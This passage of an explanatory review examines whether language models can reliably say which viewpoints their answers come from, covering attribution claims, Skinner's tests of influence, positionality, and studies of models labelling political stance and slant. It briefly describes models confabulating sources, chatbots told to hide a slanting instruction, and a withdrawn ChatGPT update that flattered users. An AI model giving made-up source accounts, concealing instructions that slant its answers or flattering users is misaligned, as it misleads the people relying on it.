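# Can language models reliably say which viewpoints their answers come from?

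## What does it mean to say where an answer's viewpoint comes from?

Large language models are programs that write text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. ChatGPT, Claude and other chatbots run on them, and people ask these chatbots about taxes, immigration, housing and other matters on which informed people disagree. An answer to such a question usually takes a stance, which is a position for, against or neutral towards some target. Sometimes the answer also includes a statement that the stance comes from a particular source, such as a political camp, a school of economics, an article or the developer's instructions.

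The viewpoint lineage of an answer is the set of traditions, camps, authors, documents and training influences that its view comes from. A viewpoint label is a statement that accompanies a text and names the camp, school or leaning it expresses. Researchers who study whether such statements can be trusted mostly study one kind at a time, and their questions differ widely. Some test whether a model can recognise the politics of a text, others whether a citation supports the sentence it follows, and others whether a model's description of its own leaning matches its behaviour.

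### Four claims about one answer

Suppose a resident asks a chatbot whether a city should cap rents. The chatbot answers that a strict cap would protect current tenants for a few years but discourage building and repairs, so the city would do better to allow more housing and give poor tenants cash. The chatbot could add any of four statements to this answer.

| Claim | What the model might add | What would have to be true | Evidence that bears on it |
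| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Camp | "Free-market economists hold this view." | People in that camp hold it, and the answer puts it fairly | Their writings, surveys of their opinions |
| Document | "This comes from the city's housing report." | The report contains the view, and the model used the report | The text of the report, then a rerun without it |
| Cause | "My training (or my instructions) led me to this." | That training or those instructions made a difference to the answer | A comparison of models or runs that differ only in that respect |
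| Leaning | "I generally favour market solutions." | The model takes that side across many questions | Answers to a large and varied set of questions |

Any of these claims can be true while another is false. Suppose a landlords' association runs a chatbot with an instruction to argue against rent caps. "My instructions led me to this" is true of its answer, but "I generally favour market solutions" may well be false, since the same model without the instruction might defend caps on rents and on much else. Or suppose the city's report does say that caps discourage building. The claim that the answer comes from the report is still false if the model would have written the same answer without the report in its input, because "comes from" means that the model used the report, not just that the two agree.

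The camp claim can be true and still mislead. Free-market economists oppose strict rent caps, but so do many economists who vote for the left. A reader who sees only the free-market label will think the answer is more partisan than it is.

Evidence for one claim does little to support the others. A housing economist can judge the camp claim from the answer alone. To settle the cause claim, someone has to change the training or the instructions and see whether the answer changes. The leaning claim is about a pattern across answers, so a single answer about rents is very weak evidence for or against it.

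### How a view gets into an answer

The cause claim is the hardest of the four to define, because a view can enter an answer at many points. *From Bias to Positionality* (Murray-Rust, Giaccardi and colleagues, 2026) arranges these points in layers. Its key term, positionality, means the position from which someone speaks. The term comes from feminist philosophy of knowledge, where scholars hold that every claim to knowledge is made from some position.

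The bottom layer is all the text that exists, which on the subject of rents includes economics textbooks, tenants' leaflets, landlords' newsletters, court rulings and novels about wicked landlords. Developers collect and filter part of this text, and in pretraining the model learns to predict what remains. Filters can have unintended effects. Murray-Rust and colleagues give the example of C4, a text collection whose makers tried to remove harmful content and in doing so stripped out African-American English and LGBTQ text. A filter against abusive language could similarly remove some tenants' complaints about their landlords, even though no document would record a decision to favour landlords.

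Post-training then turns the text predictor into an assistant with particular habits and values. Paid raters compare answers, and the company writes down how the assistant should behave, as Anthropic does in its constitution for Claude. If the raters prefer answers that give the builders' side as well as the tenants', the model will gradually write more answers like that.

A business that deploys the assistant usually adds a system prompt, a set of instructions placed before the user's message. Most platforms keep these prompts secret and instruct the model to conceal them, so a user who gets a slanted answer about rents generally cannot tell whether an instruction slanted it. The application may also run a search and add the documents it finds to the model's input (retrieval-augmented generation), in which case the answer depends heavily on which reports about rent control rank highest.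 Finally, the conversation itself can shape the answer, as when a user asks "Why do rent caps fail?", which assumes that they do.

These upper layers can outweigh the lower ones. Murray-Rust and colleagues cite an audit in which the framing of the context explained about 90% of the variance in answers to a political-compass questionnaire, which places people on left-right and authoritarian-libertarian axes. That share depends on how widely the auditors varied the framing, but it is still a reason to be cautious about inferring a fixed leaning from a handful of answers. However, Murray-Rust and colleagues also cite work in which a model's own position persisted under a persona that users had asked it to adopt.

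At each layer they separate the positions of the people who built it, the position those people intended the system to have, and the position the system takes in practice. Existing disclosures cover these very unevenly. Companies publish their intentions for almost every layer, and these tend towards neutrality. Evidence about behaviour comes mostly from outside auditors. Businesses that deploy models mostly publish nothing about the combined effect of all the layers beneath their product, which is what the resident asking about rents would want to know.

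"My training led me to this" is therefore a vague claim, since it could refer to the filter, the raters or the company's written principles. A more useful claim names the layer and implies that the answer would have been different if that layer had been different. But a layer can influence an answer without meeting this condition. If the pretraining text and the system prompt are each enough to produce an answer against rent caps, removing either one leaves the answer unchanged, and a test that removes one layer at a time would wrongly rule out both. An investigator has to vary the layers together as well as one by one.

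### Resemblance and descent

Historians of ideas faced a version of this problem long before chatbots existed. In *The Limits of Historical Explanations*, Skinner (1966) objected to how historians explain one thinker by the influence of another. Typically, a historian finds doctrines in Locke that resemble doctrines in Hobbes and infers that Hobbes influenced Locke. But the resemblance might be chance, or it might equally come from another writer with similar views. Skinner argued that retreating to a weaker claim about echoes and hints makes matters worse, because it then means only that Locke sometimes reminds the historian of Hobbes.

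Skinner developed his conditions for saying that one writer influenced another in that paper and a better-known essay, *Meaning and understanding in the history of ideas* (1969). The later writer must have known the earlier writer's work, could not have found the idea in anybody else, and could not have arrived at it independently. Skinner admits that the last condition is very difficult to show. The supposed influences of Hobbes on Locke and of Bolingbroke on Burke both fail this standard.

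The same conditions apply to an answer about rents. In 1946 the economists Milton Friedman and George Stigler published *Roofs or Ceilings?*, a pamphlet against rent ceilings, and a chatbot that argues against them might well say its answer comes from Friedman and Stigler. The model's training data quite possibly included the pamphlet, though an outsider can seldom check. But the model could certainly have learned the argument elsewhere, since introductory economics textbooks teach it. It could probably also have put the argument together from general material about price ceilings and a few facts about housing. So the claim of descent fails the second condition and probably the third, however closely the answer resembles the pamphlet.

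A line of probability makes the same point more exactly:

odds of descent after seeing the resemblance = odds of descent before × P(resemblance if descent) ÷ P(resemblance if no descent)

Suppose a model produces the argument about discouraged building 98% of the time if the pamphlet was in its training data and 97% of the time if it was not. The ratio is about 1.01, so the resemblance is almost no evidence that the answer came from the pamphlet. A repeated misprint is much stronger evidence. If the city's housing report gives the vacancy rate as 31% when the true figure is 3.1%, and the answer repeats 31%, hardly any other source could account for it. Most political opinions consist of commonplace arguments rather than peculiar details like this, so resemblance is usually poor evidence of where they came from.

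Skinner also argues in the 1966 paper that asking the author does not settle where an idea came from. When a writer acknowledges an influence, the historian learns that the writer makes this claim, and perhaps something about the writer's character, but not whether the claim is true. The writer may have picked up the ideas second-hand, or may have named a fashionable authority to share its prestige or to hide a less respectable source. A chatbot's statement that "this comes from the housing report" is the same sort of testimony, though it can be explained without a motive, since such statements often follow similar answers in the text from which the model learned. A plausible account of sources or reasons that is not based on what happened is called a confabulation.

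People who study models have a big advantage over historians, though, because they can run controlled experiments. Part of Skinner's scepticism rests on the fact that nobody can do this with the past, for example by bringing up Locke again in a world without Hobbes. A researcher can take the housing report out of the model's input, ask the question fifty more times and count how often the warning about building disappears. The same test works for the system prompt. Testing pretraining this way would mean training the model again without the pamphlet, which is rarely affordable for a large model, so Skinner's doubts still mostly apply there.

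Skinner's conditions are probably too strict to adopt in full. He has since called this early campaign philosophically ill-judged, and historians of political thought have gone back to arguing about who influenced whom. A model's view on rents may well draw on thousands of texts, none of them necessary, and a rule that counts only indispensable sources would leave that view with no sources. It makes more sense here to treat influence as a matter of degree. But the burden of proof stays where Skinner put it, on the person or program that claims a view came from a particular source.

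These conditions don't apply to the camp claim, which asserts only a resemblance. But a different warning does apply, that readers may find what they expect. The 1969 essay ridicules a debate over whether Marsilius of Padua, a fourteenth-century writer, had a doctrine of the separation of powers, because the history on which that doctrine rests was first suggested some two centuries after he died. Someone who approaches every text with the labels "left" and "right" is in similar danger of finding a side in an answer that says little more than that repairs cost money.

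### Nowhere, everywhere or somewhere

Although an answer's lineage is this hard to establish, *AI Is Not Your Friend* (Caulfield, 2025), an essay for *The Atlantic*, argues that chatbots should offer one. Caulfield wrote it after OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update that flattered users too heavily, but he also objects to giving chatbots opinions at all. He proposes a rule of "no answers from nowhere", under which a chatbot should advance no opinion without tying it to the statements, theories or practices of identifiable people. Asked to judge a haiku, it would explain how a formalist would see the poem and then how an experimental poet might, with links to examples of each. Caulfield compares such an answer to a map of a city, and today's chatbots to turn-by-turn navigation, which gets drivers to the right address without teaching them the layout of the town.

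Early chatbots could not have followed the rule because they produced what Caulfield calls "information smoothies", in which the individual sources could no longer be identified. Chatbots can now search and cite, so one could answer the question about rents by setting out what a price theorist, a tenants' union and a city planner each think of a rent cap, with links to all three.

That would be an improvement for many readers, but it leaves two problems. Citing a source for a sentence doesn't show that the sentence came from that source. Something also has to choose which traditions to include, and an account of the rent debate that omits the tenants' unions could still have an impeccable source for every line.

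Murray-Rust and colleagues build their whole argument on choices of this kind. Bias, they point out, means deviation from a standard. When a bank uses software to approve loans, the law can supply the standard. When somebody asks an open question about rents there is no decision to audit and no agreed correct answer to compare with, so "unbiased" has no clear meaning, and it makes more sense to ask where the answer is spoken from. Every model rests on a particular corpus, particular raters, one company's specification and one deployer's prompt. A neutral tone does not cancel any of that. Readers, meanwhile, give models more credit than they have earned, and it is easier to contest a position when someone has stated it. (Some scholars want developers to publish positionality statements for AI, modelled on those that social scientists write about themselves.)

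The authors concede that a model has no life history and cannot answer for its words as a person can. They also worry about applying a concept that marginalised people developed to explain why others disbelieved them to corporate products that people believe too readily. They argue that readers treat the output as speech whatever its metaphysical status, so the question of position is still worth asking.

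Developers, as Murray-Rust and colleagues describe them, instead present their models as even-handed, apolitical instruments with some leftover bias that further work can reduce. The aim of even-handedness is more defensible than its critics allow. Even if perfect neutrality is incoherent, it may still be possible to check whether a model writes as good an essay for rent caps as against them. A model that does so has a position of a sort, roughly that both sides deserve a competent advocate, but tenants and landlords would each have less to correct for when reading its essays and less need for a viewpoint label.

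Neuman, whom Murray-Rust and colleagues quote, argues that language models contain representations of many social identities without inhabiting any of them, and so have a "moral standpoint unavailable to individual human reasoners", which would be a view from everywhere. Murray-Rust and colleagues reply that even if the world's texts did contain all of human life, a model gets only a sample of them, which raters and companies then shape. They describe such a model as speaking from "a *somewhere* that has forgotten its address".

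An informal trial in Inference Magazine's *Meaning and Understanding in the Mind of A Language Model* weakly supports the reply. The writer asked several AI systems to explain, in terms a Viking would have recognised, why anyone would have crossed the sea in a longboat. The answers were full of Romantic ideas about sublime nature, which belong to a much later age. This is one person's impression of a few unnamed systems, but it suggests how a model might express many positions and still frame them all in the same modern way. The essay's own ideal is a model that adopts a political frame, presents the best of it and then sets it aside. Its author considers a "post-ideological" model neither desirable nor possible.

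Murray-Rust and colleagues seem to have the stronger argument. If every model's answers reflect some viewpoint, then someone could in principle disclose where that viewpoint comes from. But the model itself may not be able to, just as people may not hear their own accents.

### What a reliable disclosure has to pass

Accuracy is the obvious requirement. If the label on the rent answer is "free-market economics", free-market economists had better hold the view.

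Whatever the disclosure names, such as a document or an instruction, must also have affected the answer. The requirement is stricter when the model describes itself, because the description can be true by luck. A model that prints "I lean left" whenever anyone asks will be right if it does lean left, even if its leaning has no effect on what it prints. A self-report is grounded if it is true and was caused by the fact it describes. Researchers can test this by changing the fact, for instance by training the model to lean the other way, and seeing whether the self-report changes too.

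A labeller's errors should not all favour one side. Suppose a labeller classifies 100 answers about rent caps, 50 in favour and 50 against, all of them partisan. It marks all 50 favourable answers and 40 of the others "partisan", and marks the remaining 10 "neutral economics". The labeller is 90% accurate, but every mistake gives the case against caps an authority that the case for them never gets, and the accuracy figure doesn't show this.

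Leaving out something important can do as much damage as an error. For example, the landlords' association's chatbot may correctly cite the city's housing report but not mention that it was instructed to argue against caps. No disclosure can list everything that fed into an answer, so the test has to be whether it omits anything that would change how a reasonable reader takes the answer.

A disclosure should also be stable when the question is reworded. "Should a city cap rents?" and "Is rent control a good idea?" are nearly the same question, so if the two answers agree in substance, their labels should agree too. The label should also change when the substance does, so a labeller that always prints the same word does not meet this requirement.

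Finally, readers have to understand the attribution. Some will take "market-oriented" as a warning and others as a credential. "Based on the city's housing report" may lead some to think the city opposes rent caps, when the report only listed the arguments on both sides.

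## How accurately do models label a text's political side?

A reader who knows some politics can check from the text alone a claim about which camp holds a view, such as "free-market economists hold this view". Political scientists now use language models to label thousands of speeches, tweets and news articles, so many of them have compared the models' labels with those of human readers. Most of these comparisons use texts that people wrote rather than chatbots' answers, but the task is much the same.

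### From a text to a label

Stance detection is the simplest version of the task. A researcher picks a target, such as rent caps, and a set of labels, usually "for", "against" and "neutral". People label a sample of texts to provide the reference labels. A model then labels the same texts, and the researcher counts how often its labels match the reference labels. The test is "zero-shot" if the model gets instructions but no worked examples.

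Stance is different from tone. A tenant who writes "I'm furious that the council scrapped the rent cap" is angry but supports the cap. *Enhancing user stance detection on social media using language models* (Bhattacharya, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) also separates stances, which people express in public, from attitudes, which they hold in private. A label on a chatbot's answer describes the answer's stance, so it can be right even if the model has no settled opinion about rent caps.

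Left-right classification combines positions on different issues into one label for the whole text, so the labeller needs a rule for which positions count as left or right. *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias* (2026) uses a five-point scale from far left to far right. Under its instructions, criticism of free-market policies or abortion restrictions counts as left, and criticism of high taxes or abortion rights counts as right. An article that criticizes both high taxes and abortion restrictions fits both descriptions.

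Some left-wing economists oppose rent caps, so a stance on one issue doesn't settle a text's ideology. Faulborn, Sen and colleagues (2025), in *Only a Little to the Left*, score economic and cultural questions separately because, according to recent political science, two dimensions describe American opinion better than one. On a single scale, someone who is right-wing on taxes and left-wing on abortion averages out in the centre, next to people with no strong views on either.

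The centre label is ambiguous in another way. *The explanation makes sense* (2026) defines "center" in its instructions to models as covering both publications without much political bias and publications that balance left and right perspectives. A weather report and a debate between a landlord and a tenant would therefore get the same label.

### Measuring a labeller

Suppose a chatbot gives 1,000 answers about rents, and 50 of them (5%) express a minority view, such as that the city should take over all rented housing. A labeller with 90% sensitivity to this view flags 45 of those 50 answers. If its specificity is also 90%, it correctly leaves 855 of the other 950 unflagged.

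| | Labelled "minority view" | Labelled "other" | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Answer expresses the minority view | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| Answer expresses another view | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| Total | 140 | 860 | 1,000 |

Only 45 of the 140 "minority view" labels are right, or about 32%. This share is the labeller's precision. Recall is another name for sensitivity, here 90%. The F1 score combines precision and recall and is low if either is low:

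F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.32 × 0.90 ÷ (0.32 + 0.90) ≈ 0.47

When there are several labels, researchers often calculate F1 for each one and take the average, which they call macro-F1.

The labeller's accuracy is 90%, which sounds good until one notices that a program that never used the minority label would get 95%. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement that two labellers would reach by chance:

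kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

The labeller's and the reference's labels would match by chance on "minority view" in 0.05 × 0.14 of cases and on "other" in 0.95 × 0.86 of cases, a total of 0.824. Kappa is therefore (0.900 − 0.824) ÷ (1 − 0.824), or about 0.43. The program that never uses the minority label gets a kappa of zero. Krippendorff's alpha, another common measure, similarly corrects for chance agreement and works for more than two labellers.

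Precision is poor in this example because the view is rare. If half the answers expressed it, 90% of the same labeller's "minority view" labels would be right. At 5%, even raising specificity to 99% would bring precision to only 83%. The labeller also applies the label to 14% of answers, almost three times the view's true share. Labels such as "far left", "far right" or the name of a small school are likely to have the same problem, because most answers fit none of them.

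All these measures treat the reference labels as correct, but people often disagree about politics. If two experts agree on 70 articles out of 100, a model that copies one of them perfectly will score only 70% against the other. In Faulborn and colleagues' study, two authors sorted survey statements by whether agreeing with them was left-wing or right-wing, and their agreement with each other had a kappa of 0.77. The statements were short, and most came from questionnaires designed to measure political views, so longer and vaguer texts should be harder to label.

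A model's measured accuracy can, however, exceed the rate at which human labelers agree with each other. A model trained on one team's labels can learn that team's labeling habits, and may then match the team's labels better than an equally careful outsider would.

### How models compare with people

Early results were positive. *LLMs4All* (2025), a review of language models across academic fields, cites work by Törnberg in which GPT-4 beat both expert coders and crowd workers at classifying political tweets. More recent studies suggest that a model's accuracy depends heavily on the question it is asked.

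*Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (Nakamura, Tan and Yean, 2026) is one of the broadest comparisons of human and model labelling. The researchers chose one yes-or-no concept, such as negative campaigning or gun control, from each of 14 published political science studies and drew 100 texts per study. The three of them, all doctoral students at Harvard, labelled the texts without discussing them. Thirteen models, from Mistral 7B (released May 2024) to GPT-5.5 (released April 2026), labelled the same texts with identical instructions. The researchers also recruited 165 crowd workers in the United States to label some of the texts.

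Kennedy, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Left, Right, or Center?*, tested how well models identify overall slant. Nine models labelled 12,000 news articles whose reference labels were split evenly among left, center and right. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the most accurate, at 48%. GPT-5 was close behind, and the weakest model, Ministral 3 14B, did no better than chance.

A third comparison labels texts by whom they are biased against, if anyone, rather than as left or right. *Bridging Human and Model Perspectives* (Banik, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) used headlines and Facebook posts about the Israel–Palestine conflict, and three of the researchers supplied the reference labels.

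| Study | Task | Models against people | People against people |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nakamura and colleagues, seven tasks with higher human agreement | Yes or no to one concept | Alpha 0.47 to 0.64, leaving out Mistral 7B | Alpha 0.61 |
| Nakamura and colleagues, seven tasks with lower human agreement | Yes or no to one concept | Alpha 0.29 to 0.44, leaving out Mistral 7B | Alpha 0.28 |
| Kennedy and colleagues | Left, center or right | Kappa 0.22 (Claude Sonnet 4.5) | Not measured |
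| Banik and colleagues | Seven labels for direction of bias | Kappa 0.34 (GPT model, zero-shot) | Kappa 0.65 to 0.68 |

On Nakamura and colleagues' tasks, recent models agreed with the students about as well as the students agreed with one another, while the crowd workers did clearly worse. Models and students also had difficulty with the same texts. In the seven easier tasks, the models matched the third student 89% of the time on average when the other two students agreed, but only 66% when they disagreed. Nakamura and colleagues conclude that much of the apparent model error comes from ambiguity in the texts or the instructions.

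This is good evidence that models can apply a narrow definition as well as an attentive reader can, but not that they match specialists. The students had no training on the tasks and didn't resolve their disagreements, and the authors accept that a trained team would probably agree more. Human agreement (alpha) also ranged from 0.87 for negative campaigning to slightly below zero for emotive rhetoric, and matching people means little on tasks they can't do consistently.

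The models surely did so much worse on left, center and right partly because overall slant is vaguer than negative campaigning. The reference labels may also be a cause. Kennedy and colleagues can't confirm that their prompt matches the guidance behind the original labels, so a model could lose marks for following different rules. They also didn't have new readers label the articles, and without a human score we can't tell how much of the 52% shortfall is model error. If careful readers would match the reference only 60% of the time, the models are doing fairly well.

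The same study also suggests that obvious slant is much easier to label. Kennedy and colleagues had the models write deliberately slanted summaries of 1,000 articles, which Gemini 3 Pro then labelled. It labelled 95% of Grok 4's left-slanted summaries as left and 83% of its right-slanted ones as right, but its kappa on the original articles was only 0.21. Chatbots' answers to contested questions usually sound more like the articles than the slanted summaries, so the result on the articles is probably the better guide to how well a model would label those answers.

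Banik and colleagues found that models repeatedly confused the stance of a person quoted in a text with the stance of the text itself. A post that reports an insulting remark about Palestinians is not necessarily biased against them. Similarly, a model could easily label a chatbot's answer as taking the landlords' side when it sets out their case in order to reject it.

### Do the errors favour one side?

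The most consistent error is overusing the center label. All the commercial models that Kennedy and colleagues tested did this, and most mislabelled summaries were wrongly labelled center. Kennedy and colleagues suspect that safety training makes models more likely to choose cautious labels, but they didn't test this.

*Two Wrongs, No Right* (Kotte, 2026) found the same drift in stance detection. Three small open models, each with about 7 billion parameters, labeled 280 tweets about abortion. In the reference labels, 67.5% of the tweets were against abortion. Mistral and Qwen each labeled 43.9% as against, and Zephyr labeled 27.9%. Many of the opposing tweets they missed were labeled neutral. Someone who relied on Zephyr would think the tweets were fairly evenly split, when most opposed abortion.

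It's less clear whether this error favours a side. Opponents of abortion outnumbered supporters by about four to one in these tweets, so a model that wrongly labelled the same share of each group neutral would mislabel far more opponents. Kotte's prevalence figures show that the models understated opposition, but not that they mislabelled a larger share of opponents than of supporters.

A correct total can also hide errors. On a separate set of tweets, Zephyr estimated that 43.0% were hate speech, which was exactly the true figure. But it had missed 31.6% of the hateful tweets and wrongly flagged 23.9% of the others, and the two errors cancelled out.

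The best-known evidence that models' errors lean to one side comes from Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026). In *Political Alignment in Large Language Models*, they asked 26 models to rate 1,063 news articles from −3 (far left) to +3 (far right). The ratings averaged 0.26 points to the left of the reference labels, and 24 of the 26 models erred in that direction. The models correctly identified 19.2% of far-left articles and 2.1% of far-right articles.

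The contrast between the far-left and far-right results is weaker evidence than it looks. The 26 models gave 78 ratings of far-left articles, which implies only three articles, while the 728 far-right ratings cover 28 articles. The models gave about 15 correct ratings in each group, so one unusual far-left article could have produced most of the difference.

Average ratings are more informative than the share of exact hits. Extreme articles sit at the ends of the scale, −3 and +3, so models can only misrate them towards the middle, and the average error gives the average rating. Far-left articles averaged about −1.7 and far-right ones about +1.1. Models rated both groups much too close to the middle, with an added leftward shift of about a quarter of a point, roughly the same as their shift overall. Beyond that shift, they don't seem to be especially bad at recognizing far-right articles.

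Sakhawat and colleagues interpret the overall shift of −0.26 as a tendency to rate neutral articles as slightly left-leaning. But that figure covers all the articles, not just the neutral ones, and the reference labels average slightly right of centre. A program that rated every article zero would therefore show a shift of about −0.09 without leaning either way. Most of the shift remains after allowing for this.

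The reference labels are a bigger worry because they describe outlets, not individual articles. They come from Ground News, a news aggregator that combines ratings from three organisations. A football report from a far-right website is labelled far right, so a model that sensibly rates it neutral is scored as making a large error. If the right-wing outlets in the sample publish more such routine material than the left-wing ones, the models will seem to lean left even if they don't. Ruling this out would require labels for individual articles.

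Still, a shift in the same direction across 24 models matters because readers would see mildly left-leaning answers labeled as left, but mildly right-leaning ones often labeled as neutral.

Errors can also depend on how a text is written. *Are Stereotypes Leading LLMs' Zero-Shot Stance Detection?* (Dubreuil, Gourru and colleagues, 2025) tested five older models, including GPT-3.5 and versions of Llama and Mistral with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The study scored the complexity of posts by word and sentence length, then compared how often the models recognised a given stance in simple and complex posts. Mistral was about 40 percentage points less likely to recognise opposition to marijuana in simply written posts than in the others. Several models also tended to label complex posts as supporting Barack Obama.

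These results are suggestive, but complex posts differ from simple ones in more than style. They may contain more quotation or sarcasm, for example, and nobody rewrote the same post in both styles to rule out such differences. The marijuana collection had only 626 posts, 71% of them in favour, so there can't have been many simply written posts against it.

The paper's abstract also reports a link between African American dialect and opposition to Donald Trump. But the results section describes very little bias related to dialect, and the Trump link appears mainly in one small model, FLAN-T5. The dialect sample was 339 of nearly 21,000 tweets.

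### What a name does to a label

A model's label might depend on who wrote a text as well as on what it contains. The clearest test is to change only the author's name.

Vallejo Vera and Driggers (2024), in *Bias in LLMs as Annotators*, reused an experiment in which ten people had read 200 statements about immigration, taken from Austrian election manifestos, and labelled each as positive, negative or neutral towards immigration. The original researchers, Ennser-Jedenastik and Meyer, had removed the parties' names and then randomly added one of four party names or none. Vallejo Vera and Driggers gave every version of every statement to GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Llama 3.1.

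The table shows how much each name changed the log-odds of a favourable label compared with no name, as estimated by a statistical model that accounts for differences between statements. A positive number means the name made a favourable label more likely.

| Party named | Position | Effect on human coders | Effect on models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Greens | Furthest left of the four | +1.06 | +2.19 |
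| Social Democrats | Centre-left | 0.00 | +1.03 |
| People's Party | Centre-right | −0.09 | −0.37 |
| Freedom Party | Far right | −0.80 | −2.77 |

People reacted only to the names of the Greens and the Freedom Party, while the models reacted to all four party names. Vallejo Vera and Driggers conclude that names affect models more than people, but this depends partly on the statistical method. In the analysis behind the table, the Greens' name made models 46 percentage points more likely to give a positive label and people 22 points more likely. A simpler analysis that ignores differences between statements gives 14 points for the models. The effect of the Social Democrats' name on models is more convincing, because it appears in both analyses and the name had no effect on people.

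Whether this is an error depends on what the label is meant to describe. One of the statements calls for "a modern and objective immigration policy", which could mean almost anything. If the Freedom Party wrote it, it probably means fewer immigrants, and a reader who knows Austrian politics would be right to take that into account. But the party's name is much better evidence of what the party wants than of what the sentence expresses, and a viewpoint label on a chatbot's answer is supposed to describe the answer. An answer shouldn't be labeled right-wing just because it mentions Milton Friedman once in passing.

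*Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models* (Germani and Spitale, 2025) reports a much larger test of a related effect. Four models (OpenAI's o3-mini, DeepSeek Reasoner, Grok 2 and Mistral) wrote 4,800 short statements on 24 contested topics. Each model then rated how far it agreed with every statement under ten conditions, for a total of 192,000 ratings. In one condition the prompt gave no author, and in the others it attributed the statement to a person, to a person from France, China or the United States, or to an AI system.

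When no author was named, average agreement was above 90% for most combinations of writer and rater. Attributing the text to "a person from China" lowered agreement for all four models, most of all for DeepSeek Reasoner, a Chinese model. Its average fell by about 6 points across all topics and by about 24 points on international politics, where Grok 2's fell by 14 points and o3-mini's by less than 3.

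DeepSeek's agreement with a statement in favour of Taiwan's independence was 85% when the author was described as "a person" and 0% when described as "a person from China". Its written reasoning was that a Chinese person would be expected to support the One-China principle. The model seems to have judged both the view and whether it suited the supposed author. On the war in Gaza, however, DeepSeek agreed very slightly more with statements attributed to a Chinese author, so the effect isn't a uniform bias against Chinese authors.

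The experiment shows that an author's nationality can change a model's judgement of identical words. It measured agreement with a text rather than labels for the text's political side, so it doesn't show that a Chinese name would turn a "left" label into a "right" one. Together with the Austrian results, though, it is a good reason to doubt labels from any system that is given the author's name.

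### Where left and right divide differently

The Austrian experiment avoids the words "left" and "right" by asking about immigration. Many other studies apply American definitions, which don't always fit other countries' politics. The five-point scale, with its rules about abortion and taxes, would be little help in classifying an argument about Taiwan. Sakhawat and colleagues acknowledge that Ground News uses an American left-right spectrum too. They also cite work by Prama and Islam that found discrepancies between models' and expert journalists' assessments of Bangladeshi news outlets.

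*An evaluation of LLMs for political bias in Western media* (2026) describes how BERT, an older language model, and two newer ones, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3, sorted articles from the British newspaper *The Guardian* into left, centre and right. One model labelled a photo feature about the Finnish–Russian border "right", while the other two labelled it "centre". Two models labelled a picture of a Russian Sami smoking fish "left", and one labelled it "centre". The scheme had no label for articles without political content, so the models had to give the fish picture a political label.

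Banik and colleagues' labels suit their subject better, because "biased against Israel" means much the same in India as in the United States. They also include "unclear" and "not applicable". Even so, the zero-shot GPT model's kappa was only half the kappa between human annotators, so suitable labels don't make the task easy.

### Which remedies work?

Blind labelling, in which the labeller doesn't see who wrote a text, removes the effect of a stated name. Germani and Spitale used it as their baseline, as did Vallejo Vera and Driggers. Neither study shows that blind labels are more accurate, and for a vague sentence they may be less so. Making a text anonymous can also take more than removing names. Ennser-Jedenastik and Meyer removed party names, gender-sensitive language and references to neighbouring sentences, presumably because such wording can reveal the party. Some labelling prompts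 instead draw attention to the source. One version in *The explanation makes sense* lists outlets that are usually in the centre, such as BBC News and Forbes, which encourages the model to label the outlet rather than the text.

Running several models on the same text is an easy way to find texts whose labels may be contestable, because the models tend to split more on them. Nakamura and colleagues measured how evenly their 13 models split on each text. In the easier tasks, when the students disagreed about a text, the average split was about what two dissenting models out of 13 would produce. When the students were unanimous, it was less than a third of that.

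A vote among models can't correct an error that they share, and they seem to share a tendency to label too many texts as centrist. *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026), which audits the neutrality of two online encyclopedias, tries to avoid shared errors by using judges with different political leanings, including Claude, Grok, DeepSeek and Mistral. The idea is sensible, but there is little evidence for it. Sakhawat and colleagues found no significant link between a model's own political leaning and its labelling errors, and Grok 4's ratings were further left of the reference than the average model's. With only 26 models, the study could have missed a modest link.

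Better instructions are the best-supported way to improve labeling. Nakamura and colleagues rewrote the definitions for one of their 14 tasks, added rules about what to include and explained how to treat mixed cases. Agreement among the students rose from an alpha of about 0.27 to 0.64, and most of the recent models also improved. Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B got worse, apparently because they couldn't handle the longer instructions. The GPT model in Banik and colleagues' study also agreed better with people when it had definitions of the labels.

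Kotte tried different changes to the prompt and had less success. The prompts added a warning about safety and fairness, told the model that it was a labelling function, or let it reason before answering. None of these changes worked across all three models, and the safety warning lowered Mistral's estimate of opposition to abortion from 43.9% to 37.1%. Explaining what a label means seems to help more than telling a model how to behave.

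Researchers who only need an average can use model labels to reduce the number of human labels they collect. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) describes a method for doing this and tests it on 8,296 news articles, scoring left as 0, center as ½ and right as 1. The true average was 0.52, and the method's 95% confidence intervals contained it at least 95% of the time, even when the analyst checked them repeatedly as labels came in. The method would be useful for estimating the average slant of a chatbot's answers, but it doesn't correct the labels on individual answers.

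Nakamura and colleagues suggest reporting a range when some texts have no single right label. If 400 of 1,000 answers are clearly left-leaning, 500 clearly aren't and 100 could be labeled either way, the left-leaning share is between 40% and 50%.

A classifier can abstain, declining to label an answer when the evidence is too weak. Faulborn and colleagues trained a classifier to decide whether a model's answer agreed with a political statement, disagreed with it, was neutral or was unrelated. They kept only the labels in which the classifier had at least 90% confidence. It reached a macro-F1 of 0.93 on those, but this excluded about a third of the data. The excluded answers were probably the vague and two-sided ones, so the 0.93 applies to answers that were easier to classify.

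Their study also comes closest to testing issue-level labels. The classifier judged each answer against one specific statement, and the researchers later worked out economic and cultural leanings from many such judgements. Judging an answer against one statement is much easier than deciding whether the whole answer is left or right, and it gives the reader something more definite to dispute. For the rent answer, "opposes a strict rent cap, supports cash help for poor tenants" would be a more informative label than "centre-right". However, none of these studies labelled the same texts both ways to measure how much accuracy the narrower labels gain.

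## Can models match an idea to the right school or thinker?

Left-right labels are hard to check because readers disagree about where the boundaries lie. Attributions to schools of thought with names, founders and written positions are easier to check. If a model attributes a ruling to the Hanafi school of Islamic law, or a principle to the philosopher John Rawls, researchers can look it up.

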